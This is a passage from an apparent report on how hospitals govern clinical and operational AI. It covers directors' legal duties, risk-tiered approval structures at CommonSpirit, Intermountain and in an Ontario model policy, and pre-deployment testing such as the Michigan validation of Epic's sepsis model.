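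### Duties of the hospital itself

An oversight suit compensates the organisation, so a patient harmed by a missed case of sepsis would instead sue the hospital, the clinicians or both for negligence.

A hospital is generally liable for the negligence of its employees. Many states also recognise corporate negligence, in which the hospital itself is at fault. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a hospital must keep its facilities and equipment safe, choose competent doctors, oversee those who practise there, and adopt and enforce adequate policies. The patient must show that the hospital knew or should have known about the problem. In the sepsis example, the monthly reports to the chief medical officer could prove this, even though the directors never saw them and so are protected from a red-flag claim. The patient would still have to show that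 an alert would have led to earlier treatment and a better outcome, which can be hard to prove. Voluntary standards can also be used as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

Medicare's rule on governing bodies does not mention AI, but a related rule makes the governing body, medical staff and administrators accountable for a programme that tracks medical errors and works to reduce them. A hospital that left errors involving AI out of this programme would have trouble defending the omission. Patients generally cannot sue under these rules, but inspectors enforce them, and a hospital that does not correct serious failings can lose its Medicare payments.

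Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation under it covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, whether or not the tool uses AI. A covered hospital must make reasonable efforts to identify which of these tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. A sepsis model that uses a patient's age would be covered, but using age is not automatically unlawful. Billing or scheduling software generally falls outside this duty, although the ban on discrimination still applies to it.

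The duty to identify and assess these tools took effect on May 1, 2025. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the regulation's provisions on gender identity, which are separate from this duty. The Department of Health and Human Services enforces the regulation and could rewrite it. A board needs management to have a list of clinical tools and their inputs, because without one the hospital could not show that it had made a reasonable effort.

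### Recording visits without consent

Ambient documentation creates a more immediate legal risk, because some states forbid recording a private conversation without everyone's consent. In November 2025, a patient filed a proposed class action in San Diego County Superior Court against Sharp HealthCare, a local nonprofit health system. He alleges that an AI tool recorded his appointment without his consent and that his medical record contained a statement that he had agreed.

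California law allows damages of $5,000 per violation, even if the patient suffered no financial loss. At that rate, 10,000 unlawful recordings could in theory cost a hospital $50 million, although court awards and settlements are often much smaller.

*AI Governance Is No Longer Optional* (Batchelder and Dale, 2026), a sponsored article, describes how North Country Hospital, a small hospital in Vermont, handled consent before it introduced an AI scribe. Doctors there asked whether a patient's consent to a human scribe also covered software that stored recordings on a vendor's servers. The hospital's ethics committee recommended telling patients about the software and obtaining their spoken or written consent. The hospital also offers an alternative to patients who decline. Written consent would be easier to prove than consent recorded in a standard sentence in the note, particularly if the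 software itself drafts that sentence.

### Ontario and the European Union

Ontario gives hospital boards a more explicit duty. The Public Hospitals Act and the province's nonprofit corporations law require boards to govern the hospital's activities, and Regulation 965 requires boards to monitor them, according to a 2026 guide for directors on Mondaq. By the guide's reasoning, AI is now one of those activities, so the duty covers it without any new law. The guide grew out of one hospital's preparations for accreditation, when staff found no mention of AI as something for the board to oversee in the accreditation standards, the insurer's list of risks or the hospital's own risk framework.

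Enforcement also differs. An American board's failures tend to reach court after harm has occurred, whereas Ontario's government can appoint a supervisor to take over the board's powers while the hospital is still running. Ontario's cybersecurity regulation for public bodies took effect on July 1, 2026, and the guide expects AI regulations to follow under the same 2024 act.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the hospital and contains little about its board. A hospital that uses a high-risk AI system must follow the supplier's instructions, have trained people with real authority oversee it, monitor how it performs and keep its logs for at least six months. If the system appears to present a serious risk, the hospital must suspend it and notify the supplier and the authorities. High-risk systems include those that triage emergency patients and many that qualify as medical devices.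 In the sepsis example, these rules could have obliged the hospital to stop using the model much sooner, but they would not have guaranteed that the board heard about the missed cases.

As adopted in 2024, the Act set these duties to begin on August 2, 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the original dates may have changed and are worth checking before hospitals plan around them.

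### Peregrine's warning and the decided cases

Michael Peregrine, a lawyer at McDermott Will & Schulte who has advised healthcare boards for many years, thinks the legal position is becoming harder for directors. He and a colleague argued in *Fiduciary Engagement in Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Broccolo and Peregrine, 2021) that AI demands unusually close attention from boards, which should not leave it largely to management. In an early 2026 episode of the American Health Law Association's *Health Care Corporate Governance* podcast, he said that expectations of directors are rising fast enough to test their ability to meet them. He doubts that directors' current hours will be enough, and fears that some will resign or rely so heavily on managers and advisers that they are no longer doing their job.

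The decided cases do not show that courts expect more of directors than they used to. *Marchand* required a good-faith effort to create a reporting system, as *Caremark* had 23 years earlier, and the Boeing ruling is, if anything, more forgiving. The boards that got into trouble had neglected basic tasks. Blue Bell's directors had no system for hearing about food safety, according to the complaint, and Lemington's kept an administrator whom outside reviewers had told them to replace. Neither case depended on whether directors understood a complicated technology. *Caremark* quotes an earlier judge's remark that directors "are not specialists like lawyers or doctors".

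The law also does not treat reliance on management as a failure in itself. Pennsylvania's statute allows nonprofit directors to rely in good faith on reports from officers and outside experts whom they reasonably believe to be competent, unless they know something that makes the reliance unwarranted. A board that could not explain how a sepsis model works, but insisted on regular results from a competent person and acted on bad ones, would satisfy this standard. Peregrine's criticism of directors who give up on AI altogether because it is too complex is better supported. In a November 2025 episode of the same podcast, he called doing so catastrophic and said no liability insurance would cover it. His prediction about insurance is untested, but a board's making no effort at all is the kind of failure at issue in *Marchand*.

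He acknowledged in the same episode that there was no case law or federal statute on the board's role in AI. The higher expectations he describes come mostly from professional guidance, especially a 2024 report by the National Association of Corporate Directors. Directors may have good reasons to follow such guidance, but they can fall well short of it without being liable. Lawyers who advise boards have a commercial interest in blurring the distinction between guidance and law.

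New legislation could still prove Peregrine right. The Boeing directors benefited because many of the warnings they received were about business risks, where the law gives boards wide discretion. Peregrine points to a growing patchwork of state AI laws, and each new legal duty turns some problems that were once matters of judgement into possible violations. A board that learns of a possible violation and does nothing will have a much weaker defence than Boeing's directors had.

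## How health systems divide authority over AI

American law requires a board to have a way of hearing about serious problems, but lets each hospital decide who may approve an AI tool. The arrangements health systems have described mostly follow one chain of authority. The board adopts a policy and sets limits on risk, and its committees watch the results. Executives approve tools within those limits, usually on the advice of an AI governance committee, a management group that reviews proposals. Each tool should also have an owner who answers for its performance once it is in use. Hospitals differ in how much of this they centralise and in which decisions, if any, they send to the board.

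### From the board to the owner of a tool

*Governing AI in Ontario hospitals* (Watts, Newell and Ip, 2026), the directors' guide cited earlier on Ontario law, gives the fullest written version of the chain. Lawyers at Osler, Hoskin & Harcourt wrote the guide, which includes a sample policy for hospitals to adapt. Because the policy is a template, it can show how authority might work on paper but not how well it works in a hospital.

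Under the sample policy, the board decides how much risk to accept. It sets the thresholds above which managers must notify it of an event, and it votes on the riskiest tools. There are some uses that even the board cannot approve. Ontario law, for example, does not let software give a patient a diagnosis that no regulated professional has reviewed.

Two existing board committees oversee the results of AI use. The audit and finance committee oversees operational AI, such as scheduling and supply tools, and the quality committee oversees clinical AI. Neither committee normally approves individual tools. Executives approve most of them, and the approval a tool needs depends on its risk tier, a class of uses that share the same rules.

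| Tier | Kind of AI | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operational tools, such as bed allocation and billing | Chief information or technology officer |
| 2 | Tools that inform a clinical decision, such as alerts about deteriorating patients | Chief executive, if the senior medical officer endorses the tool |
| 3 | AI that produces its own diagnosis or recommendation, such as image-reading software | Chief executive, with the same endorsement plus privacy and legal review |
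| 4 | Agents that act across clinical systems without a person authorising each step, and the highest-risk medical software | The board, by resolution |

Some operational tools also fall into Tier 2, and for those the chief information officer needs the finance chief's agreement. In Tier 3, if the senior medical officer refuses to endorse a tool, the chief executive can go ahead only with the backing of the board's quality committee.

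The AI governance committee has at least 11 members, including a privacy officer, an ethics adviser and a frontline nurse or similar clinician. It reviews proposals and recommends a decision but cannot approve anything. This arrangement is common elsewhere. Duke-Margolis (2024), a health policy institute at Duke University, notes that top executives or the individual managers who buy the tool may make the final decision. An advisory committee therefore depends on those people taking its advice seriously.

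Tool owners are at the bottom of the chain, and the hospital's AI inventory must list them by name, not just by job title. Clinical tools need two owners, one for operations and one for clinical performance. Owners run the tool but cannot widen its use on their own authority. If a vendor plans to change the underlying model, or a department wants to use the tool for something new, the hospital must first reassess the tool and may have to approve it again in a higher tier.

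The sample policy is weakest on clerical tools with serious consequences. It puts billing in Tier 1, so a technology executive could approve a tool that suggests billing codes even if the finance chief hasn't agreed, although a coding error could affect every claim. The documents are also inconsistent about whether the AI governance committee reviews Tier 1 tools at all. Under its terms of reference, the committee recommends these tools for approval, but its listed duties include assessing only clinical tools and higher-tier operational tools. A hospital that adopts the policy should settle this, because a large share of proposals will probably fall in Tier 1.

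In Ontario, a hospital board directly employs both the chief executive and the chief of staff, a doctor who chairs the medical advisory committee and reports to the board on the practice of medicine. If that committee finds a recurring problem with the quality of care, regulations require it to tell the board's quality committee. This structure wasn't designed for AI, but it means doctors' complaints about an AI tool can reach directors without passing through the executive who approved it. In the earlier example of a failing sepsis model, the reports stopped at the chief medical officer, and a second route might have taken them further.

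### Central and distributed control

CommonSpirit Health, based in Chicago, has one of the most centralised designs. According to Wicklund (2025), in *What's Holding AI Back?*, a proposal goes first to councils on data management and patients' views, then to the Enterprise Data and AI Governance committee, and finally to an IT executive steering committee. The governance committee issues most or all of the rejections. By July 2026 it had 25 members, drawn from technology, clinical care, ethics, finance and the Catholic system's mission staff. It meets every two weeks. Managers use a dashboard, described in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI at CommonSpirit*, to track the number of tools in use, the risk of each, and the proposals under review or rejected.

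The committee can overrule people who want a tool. It dropped CommonSpirit's ambient documentation vendor during contract renegotiations because the vendor could not meet the system's requirements on the use of patients' data. Anita Ho, an ethicist at the system, said in an August 2025 webinar that reviews had also halted negotiations with vendors because of concerns about privacy and human dignity, according to Catholic Health World's *CommonSpirit reviews clinical, ethical aspects in data and AI decision-making* (2025).

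By July 2026, the committee had rejected 17 proposed uses, which the AHA presents as a sign that CommonSpirit enforces its governance. The system had 260 active tools by then, up from about 200 in October 2025, when the committee had rejected 15 proposals. Over roughly nine months, it added about 60 tools and rejected two proposals. Staff may have learned what the committee would refuse and stopped proposing it, vendors may have begun offering better terms, or the committee may have become easier to satisfy.

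Daniel Barchi, CommonSpirit's chief information officer, told Becker's Hospital Review that the refusals prove the system is a good one. They show that the committee can refuse tools, but judging whether it refuses the right ones requires knowing how the approved tools have performed.

The workload looks manageable so far. Sixty new tools over about 20 meetings is about three per meeting, not counting proposals that were withdrawn or still under review. At Inova's pace of at least 12 new features a month, the same committee would face five or six per meeting.

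Intermountain Health gives more authority over AI to the people who run the affected work. Its "PULSE teams", which include staff from several functions, evaluate, approve and introduce AI within their own domain. Clinical projects therefore do not compete with billing projects for the same resources. The teams aim to reach a decision within 30 days of an idea, but the AHA does not report how often they meet this target.

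Intermountain also has some central control. *Responsible AI governance is helping Intermountain face the headwinds* (Digital Health Insights, October 2025) described a process that began with a questionnaire and a risk assessment, after which some proposals went to an AI Governance Council. Dan Liljenquist, the chief strategy officer, says in Becker's Hospital Review's *Intermountain turns AI into a tailwind* that dozens of projects enter the process each month and that certain uses need board-level approval. The AHA reports that the chief executive, Rob Allen, chose not to create a standalone AI committee. This presumably means a board committee, since management has a council. He instead wrote responsibility for AI into the charter of every existing board committee.

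Montefiore's original governance body was small and had the authority to decide quickly. It still ran into a bottleneck because clinicians and people focused on financial return reached different conclusions about proposals, Srivastava, its data and analytics chief, told the Becker's Hospital Review panel. A small group saves time only if the people it leaves out cannot delay its decisions afterwards. A second version, launched at the start of 2026, brought clinical, nursing, finance, legal, privacy and cybersecurity staff into the process.

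The wider group's problem is volume. Montefiore had more than 80 AI tools in use and nearly 100 more in the pipeline, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems mastering subtraction in the AI era*. Srivastava is therefore designing a third version that sorts proposals by risk. Low-risk proposals would get routine approval, medium-risk ones would get a light review, and only the most complex or expensive would go to the full group. Geisinger, a Pennsylvania health system, already does something similar through the software its staff use for other technology requests. This Week Health's *Less magic, more augmentation* reports that slightly more than half of Geisinger's AI requests are low risk and get only a light review.

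Other systems mix the two approaches. Johns Hopkins Medicine (2025) recommends a central Responsible AI Council with separate subcouncils for clinical, imaging and operational tools. At Baptist Health, leaders in areas such as pharmacy and finance work under a single AI oversight committee, according to Advisory Board's *AI Lessons From Industry* (2025). Providence, a large system in the western United States, divides the work by type of risk. Its chief data officer, information security chief and chief ethicist each lead a group that reports to one generative AI council, according to HealthLeaders.

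Distributed teams are faster than central committees, but by less than it appears. A proposal at CommonSpirit waits at most two weeks for the main committee's next meeting, so most of any delay must come from preparing the evidence or from the other two steps. Central committees are more likely to have expertise in law, ethics and security, since few systems could put an ethicist on every domain team. They also prevent one department from accepting a vendor that another has refused. However, they are less likely to know how a particular clinic or billing office works.

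Either design can leave a problem without an owner. A central committee may approve a tool and move on to the next proposal, leaving nobody responsible for monitoring the tool. Watts and colleagues list this among four failures they think account for most breakdowns in AI governance after a tool goes live, though they cite no data for this. Distributed teams are more likely to lose track of a tool that spans two domains. A named owner helps in both cases, but only if that person has the time and authority to act.

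Once a hospital sorts tools by risk, who does the sorting matters more than whether control is central or distributed. A manager who wants a tool quickly has a reason to describe it as clerical. In the Ontario model, the AI governance committee runs the sorting, and the board checks each year that every tool has a tier and the right approval. That check would not reveal a tool in the wrong tier, but an internal auditor could find some of these errors with little effort by reassessing a sample of Tier 1 tools.

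AI tools reach the sorting stage only if someone proposes them. Rush partly addressed this by setting up an Office of Responsible AI to look for AI in contracts Rush had already signed. A later centre asked departments to disclose what they were using. This produced an inventory, but most of the ideas put forward came from enthusiasts or from people with a persistent vendor. Rush now has a three-person team that looks for uses of AI that fit its strategy.

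### Making one person responsible

England's National Health Service (NHS) depends more on a named clinician than on a committee. DCB0160, a national standard for organisations that deploy health IT, covers AI along with other software. It makes a clinical safety officer responsible for managing the risks of each system. According to *What is DCB0160*, a guide by the consultancy 8fold Governance, the officer must be a registered healthcare professional with training in clinical safety. The officer's work includes keeping a hazard log and recording incidents. A safety case report then summarises the evidence for top management to approve.

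Authority is therefore divided between the officer and senior managers. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 consultation questions*, the officer gives clinical sign-off that staff can use the technology safely. Senior managers accept the safety case. The hospital must also confirm that the developer meets a companion standard, DCB0129. The NHS AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells hospitals not to adopt products that do not meet the standards.

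After an AI system fails, it should be easy to find out who judged it safe. A committee of 25 makes that harder, because each member can assume that someone else examined the part that failed. But a single officer may know little about how machine learning models behave, and may find it hard to refuse a project the chief executive wants.

The standard may also be out of date. In *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap*, Khozam (2025), a pharmacist who leads on electronic prescribing at West London NHS Trust, argues that the rules suit software with fixed logic, which behaves consistently and whose risks show up in testing. Neither is reliably true of AI. Khozam says the rules were last substantially updated in 2018. The NHS is reviewing the standards, and a consultation that closed on 11 September 2026 covered whether to keep the requirement for a clinical safety officer and whether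 to vary the rules by risk. If England drops the requirement and varies the rules by risk, its system will look more like Ontario's.

Some American health systems have instead appointed a chief AI officer, an executive responsible for AI across the organisation and often for data as well. Mouneer Odeh is the first chief data and artificial intelligence officer at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, and Inova has a similar post, according to *Health systems shift AI governance as use grows* in Becker's Hospital Review. The Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, advises organisations in its playbook to name a chief AI officer "or equivalent" as the owner of their AI policy (CHAI, 2026).

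With this role in place, directors know who is responsible for AI overall, but each tool still needs its own owner, since no executive could personally follow 260 of them. The job also creates a conflict if the same person has to expand the use of AI and police it. Odeh says Cedars-Sinai is now deploying many more uses of AI while also building ways to monitor the models it has. A board could reduce the conflict by having someone else, such as the chief medical officer, confirm that clinical tools are safe.

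Montefiore decided against an "AI czar". Srivastava thinks AI is everyone's responsibility and that this frees staff to explore it in their own roles. On its own, this policy could easily leave nobody responsible for anything in particular. Montefiore limits that risk by approving each tool against a measurable target, such as a number of patient visits or an amount saved, and removing tools that miss it. Someone still has to check the results and start conversations that Srivastava admits are difficult. Unless the hospital measures safety separately, it could also keep a tool that meets its financial or volume target but harms patients.

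Jeff Gautney, the chief information officer at Rush, expects specialist AI groups to become impractical. He thinks every product will contain AI within about 18 months, so everyone in IT will need to know how to handle it. He may be right about the products, but a hospital would still need someone to set common rules for them.

### One agent under three designs

Suppose a vendor offers an agent that reads referral letters, judges how urgent each one is, books the patient with a specialist and updates the record. The agent would be making a clinical judgement about urgency as well as doing the clerical work of booking.

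At CommonSpirit, the proposal would pass through the data and patient councils, the central committee and the IT executive steering committee. Barchi has said a clinician will always come between an AI tool and a patient when the tool would otherwise diagnose or act on its own. The committee would presumably want a clinician to confirm the urgency of each referral before the agent booked anything. Management would give the final approval, so directors might first hear of the agent in a later report.

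Intermountain would first have to decide which domain the agent belonged to. A scheduling team might see it as software that fills appointment slots, and a clinical team as software that determines who waits. The risk assessment should lead to a review by the AI Governance Council, which could settle the question, and perhaps by the board. The board's quality committee would probably ask about misjudged urgency, and its finance committee about cost. Because every committee's charter mentions AI, none could say the agent was outside its responsibilities, but each might assume that another was reviewing the agent as a whole.

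In the Ontario model, the agent would fall into Tier 4 because it carries out several steps in clinical systems without anyone authorising each one. The AI governance committee would make a recommendation to the chief executive, who would take it through the quality committee to a vote of the full board. The hospital would also need an independent validation and a one-page safety case.

This could be slow, because the governance committee is required to meet only quarterly. If the board also met quarterly and neither held an extra meeting, the proposal could wait almost three months for each, or nearly six in total.

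| | CommonSpirit | Intermountain | Ontario guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main review | Central committee | Domain team, then the AI Governance Council if the risk warrants it | AI governance committee |
| Final approval | IT executive steering committee | Domain team, or the board for certain uses | Board |
| Timing | Main committee meets every two weeks | Target of 30 days | Committee and board may each meet only quarterly |
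| Likeliest weakness | Directors hear about it late | No one owns the whole agent | Delay, or redesign to avoid a board vote |

A hospital using the Ontario policy could avoid the board vote by having an employee approve each step the agent takes. The agent would probably then fall into Tier 2, where the chief executive can approve it. Requiring an employee's approval might make the agent safer, but it might become a formality if a busy clerk has to approve hundreds of steps a day.

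The guide is also unclear about which agents need a board vote. Its executive summary calls for a board resolution for "agentic AI" in general, while the policy's definition covers agents that work across clinical systems. The narrower definition is better. Under the broad one, directors would have to spend time voting on low-risk agents like Intermountain's, which sorts requests for IT help, and the number of such agents is growing quickly.

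Even under the narrow definition, a board could save time by setting limits for a whole class of agents, as in the earlier telephone example. It might bar agents from lowering a referral's urgency without a clinician's agreement. A central committee could then approve individual agents within those limits and send the rest to the board. This would combine Ontario's requirement for directors' consent with approvals almost as fast as CommonSpirit's.

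### A new board committee or the existing ones

Boards also have to choose which directors will follow AI most closely. Intermountain spreads the job across all its board committees. The Ontario guide divides it between two committees, which hold a joint review once a year. Neither creates a permanent board committee for AI. NRC Health's *Sample Charter* (2024) offers a third option, a temporary task force that recommends how the organisation should govern AI and helps the board and executives keep AI use safe. The task force can disband once the permanent arrangements are working.

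A dedicated committee would bring together the board's most knowledgeable directors. They would see results from every department and could notice that two apparently separate problems came from the same vendor. The committee would also be the obvious body to oversee a tool that works across departments, like the referral agent.

The main drawback of a separate AI committee is that it would take up directors' time, which is already short on a board that meets for about 20 hours a year. It might also make it less clear who is responsible for a clinical problem. If a sepsis model misses patients, the quality committee and the AI committee could each treat this as the other's problem. Quality committees already review deaths and serious errors, so they are better placed to see how a faulty model has affected patients.

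Board committees rarely approve individual tools in any of these designs, so speed is a minor consideration. The law doesn't clearly favour either option. In the Blue Bell and Teligent cases, plaintiffs could point out that no board committee was responsible for the main risk. A hospital can avoid that criticism by adding AI to an existing committee's charter. Intermountain's approach, which makes every committee responsible, would also avoid it, but the board should name one committee to handle anything that falls between them. Assigning AI to existing committees is probably enough for most hospitals. A permanent AI committee makes more sense for a very large system that builds its own tools or uses many high-risk agents.

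### Evidence on what works

Researchers have published many governance frameworks but have done little to test them. Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, searched eight academic databases, as well as websites and reference lists, for frameworks published since late 2014. The databases returned 10,175 records, and the full search yielded 19 frameworks. Eight were for individual organisations, and the rest were for local, national or international use. Only six came from primary research.

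Two reviewers scored each framework from 1 to 7 on five aspects of quality. Fourteen of the 19 frameworks scored 3 or lower for their development methods, and 17 scored 3 or lower for implementability, which includes whether a framework covers costs, barriers and the resources it needs. The researchers divided the frameworks into thirds by overall score and rated the top seven as high quality, so a framework could receive that rating with a score of 53%.

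All 19 frameworks favour a multidisciplinary body, so CommonSpirit's committee and Montefiore's second version fit the usual advice. The frameworks differ much more on who should do what. Alami and colleagues found the roles too varied, and too often shared among several people, to combine into one account. This literature offers no settled answer on whether a chief AI officer or a committee should have the final say.

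The researchers combined common elements of the frameworks into their own model, which they say needs expert validation and pilot testing before decision-makers use it. They also cite research suggesting that better governance often explains why some health systems outperform others with similar resources. That research covers health system governance in general, including problems such as corruption and poor coordination. It gives some reason to expect good AI governance to help, but no guidance on whether to centralise it.

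Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026) present the Healthcare AI Governance Readiness Assessment (HAIRA) in *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*. HAIRA places an organisation on one of five levels, from "Initial/Ad Hoc" to "Leading", and has benchmarks in seven areas, including organisational structure, model evaluation and monitoring. It is designed to let a hospital set a target that suits its resources, because most existing guidance assumes the staff and budget of a large academic centre.

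HAIRA rests on a review of guidance published from 2019 to 2024. The paper's abstract refers to 35 frameworks, but its results describe 29 articles. The researchers found that this literature covered organisational structure less than topics such as defining the problem and monitoring the tool, and that it contained little on how AI affects the outcomes that matter to patients, as opposed to intermediate measures such as a model's accuracy. One of the most complete frameworks came from Duke University Health System, which had used it to govern 52 models by the time of publication. This shows that a hospital can run such a process at some scale, but it doesn't show that patients benefited.

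Neither study shows that any governance structure improves patient outcomes, because both analysed written recommendations rather than comparing results at hospitals with different structures. Such a comparison would be hard to do well, since health systems with elaborate governance also tend to have more money and more data scientists, either of which could explain better results. A health system that changed its structure in some hospitals before others would produce better evidence if it measured harm from AI the same way at all of them.

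Boards may see HAIRA levels before anyone has tested the levels in this way. The annual report template in the Ontario guide has a line for the hospital's current and target level. Directors can reasonably use the level to see which recommended practices the hospital lacks, but a rise from Level 2 to Level 3 would not show that patients were any safer.

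## Review and testing before a tool is used

Whoever approves an AI tool needs evidence that it will work on the hospital's own patients. Health systems with a formal review usually follow a similar order in gathering it. Someone requests a tool, and reviewers give it a risk tier and study the vendor's evidence. The hospital then tests the tool on its own data, at first without showing staff the results. If the tool does well, a small group of staff tries it before the final decision. Duke Health in North Carolina and Stanford Health Care in California have described their procedures in unusual detail. Both are academic centres with their own data scientists, so many hospitals could copy only part of what they do.

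### From request to risk tier

Duke Health sends all technology requests through a single intake process and adds oversight if AI is involved, according to *Duke Health Tightens AI Governance, Scales Pilots* (2025). A programme called Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight provides this additional review. According to Duke Health, the programme's committee keeps a registry of algorithms and evaluates them at checkpoints from purchase or development to routine use.

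Stanford requires a FURM (Fair, Useful and Reliable AI Models) assessment for every AI system proposed for deployment. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) divides the assessment into three stages. Reviewers first decide whether the tool is worth having, then work out how to install it, and finally plan how to measure its effects.

The first stage can begin before a model exists. Reviewers draw the proposed workflow, mark each point where the model's output would lead someone to act, and look for alternatives to AI. They then simulate the workflow with the program APLUS, which accounts for both the model's accuracy and the staff's capacity to respond. A model that correctly flags 50 patients a day is of limited use to a clinic that can see ten. Financial analysts estimate what the tool will cost to run. Ethicists interview developers, clinicians and patient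 representatives about issues including who will be responsible for the model's performance and whether staff can switch it off.

Once reviewers know what a tool will do, they can decide how much more review it needs. Duke has a fast track for some tools. When Stanford staff wanted to use GPT-4 to draft replies to patients' messages, the team skipped the usefulness and financial estimates and did only the ethical assessment before the pilot.

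That was quick, but it meant that the quality of the replies had to be checked during the pilot. Researchers at Duke later tested the draft replies in Epic's software and found that the models did well on tone and readability but left gaps in the answers, according to a summary in Duke Health's *Publications*. A patient may not notice that a friendly, well-written reply is incomplete.

### The vendor's evidence

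Duke Health's *Impact Potential Checkpoint* (2024), a draft form for the fast track, lists what is needed for a tool from an outside company, including published evidence that the tool is clinically valid, a plan for local validation and a definition of "baseline truth", the answer against which Duke will judge the tool. Choosing that definition takes some thought for a condition like sepsis, which no single test can confirm, because a model can look accurate under one definition and poor under another. Duke also wants an assessment of the possible consequences of false alarms, missed cases and hallucinations (false statements that generative AI sometimes produces).

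Federal rules have made some of a vendor's evidence easier to get. Since January 2025, developers of federally certified EHR software have had to give users a plain-language description of each predictive tool they supply with it. The description has 31 items, including the tool's intended use, its known risks, the data behind it, how developers tested it for accuracy and fairness, and how often they update it. Developers can mark the results of testing on outside data as unavailable if they have none, and they don't have to describe tools that the hospital bought from someone else. In December 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed dropping these disclosure requirements, so hospitals should check whether they still apply. Either way, a hospital can ask for the same items in its contract.

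Independent evidence is harder to find. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags* reports that outside evaluation of AI models is not yet standard practice in healthcare. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises some AI tools as medical devices but lacks the means to assess how they perform afterwards. Duke accepts FDA clearance as evidence but also expects results from its own test environment.

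### The 2021 study of Epic's sepsis model

The first version of Epic's sepsis model shows why a vendor's figures are not enough. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted it with little independent evidence of how well it worked. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on the records of 38,455 stays at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019 (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*). Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%.

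Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. At Michigan it was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The researchers also evaluated the model at an alert threshold of 6, within the range Epic recommended.

| Result at a threshold of 6 | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| Model flagged the patient | 6,971 (18% of all stays) |
| Flagged patient had sepsis | 843 (12% of those flagged) |
| Model missed a patient with sepsis | 1,709 (67% of sepsis cases) |

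The model's sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it flagged, was 33%. Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Clinicians were already treating many of the patients with sepsis whom the model flagged. Only 183 of the flagged patients with sepsis had not received antibiotics promptly, and these were the patients an alert could most plausibly have helped.

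Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model, as hospitals are supposed to do before they use it. This is a fair criticism of the exact figures, but it also supports the main point, since a model that needs tuning at each hospital needs testing there too.

In October 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it. It also made the model rely less on clinicians' orders for antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection, so a model that reacts to the order can look accurate while flagging only what the doctor already suspects.

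In later research on the original model, Kamran and colleagues (2024), also at Michigan, measured an AUC of 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded predictions made after clinicians had recognised the problem, the model performed about as well as chance. Lyons and colleagues (2023) found that its performance varied even among nine hospitals in one network.

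The second version still needs local work. In the four-system study described earlier, Michigan needed a much lower threshold than Emory to catch the same share of cases. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more patients than intended.

### Silent tests, bias checks and pilots

The Michigan researchers used old records, which is the cheapest way to test a model. The next step is a silent test, in which the model runs on current patients' data but clinicians don't see its output. Callahan and colleagues use this test to check that the data arrive as expected, that the results match those from old records, and that neither changes during the test. A model that worked well on complete records might do badly on live ones if, for example, laboratory results arrive several hours late.

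Duke Health asks for similar evidence at its second checkpoint. Its draft form, *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024), calls for results from current patients, a review of a few charts, and an assessment of missing data. The team must also have a training plan, a fact sheet for users, and criteria for updating or retiring the tool.

Both health systems check for bias, meaning worse performance or worse consequences for some groups of patients. The obvious method is to compare the model's sensitivity between groups, but a short test may include too few cases. Suppose a silent test covers 1,000 hospital stays and 7% of patients develop sepsis, as at Michigan. A group that makes up a tenth of patients would have about seven cases. If the model caught four of them, its sensitivity for that group would be 57%, but catching one more or one fewer would change this to 71% or 43%. The hospital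 would need more than 14,000 stays to see 100 cases in the group, and even then the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way. Finding no bias in a small test is therefore weak evidence that the model is unbiased, and the hospital should keep checking after launch.

Some kinds of bias do not show up in accuracy figures. Stanford assessed a model that would identify cancer patients likely to need emergency care, so that nurses could contact them first. Because its developers had trained it on patients who came to the emergency department, the ethics reviewers worried that it would direct help towards people who readily seek care and away from those who don't. Another model was meant to find more cases of peripheral arterial disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs, among patients who are not white men, but Stanford's data suggested that most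 of the patients it would screen were white.

In a pilot, staff see the model's output and act on it. Stanford calls this a "loud" deployment and may randomise it to compare similar patients with and without the tool. A pilot can reveal problems that a silent test cannot, such as nurses ignoring alerts because there are too many.

*Bridging the governance gap in health artificial intelligence* (Cary, Russell and colleagues, 2026) recommends involving nurses well before review and testing, when the hospital chooses the problem and the vendor. It cites the Epic sepsis model as evidence that patients may be harmed when a tool doesn't suit the conditions on the ward. The Michigan study measured accuracy, not injuries, so it supports this only indirectly. Cary and colleagues acknowledge that few studies have measured how much nurses' involvement improves a tool. Still, nurses receive many of the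 alerts, and asking them takes little effort.

Generative AI is harder to test because there is rarely one correct output. A reviewer has to compare a draft note with what the doctor and patient said. Raj Ratwani, a researcher at MedStar Health, said his organisation's evaluations had found several errors per visit, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*. Some drafts left out critical information and others included things that should not have been there. Researchers at Duke have proposed testing these tools with a method called SCRIBE, which combines expert review, automated scoring and simulated difficult cases. A hospital without the staff for that could still have clinicians check a few dozen drafts against recordings, if patients have agreed to this use.

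### Approval with conditions

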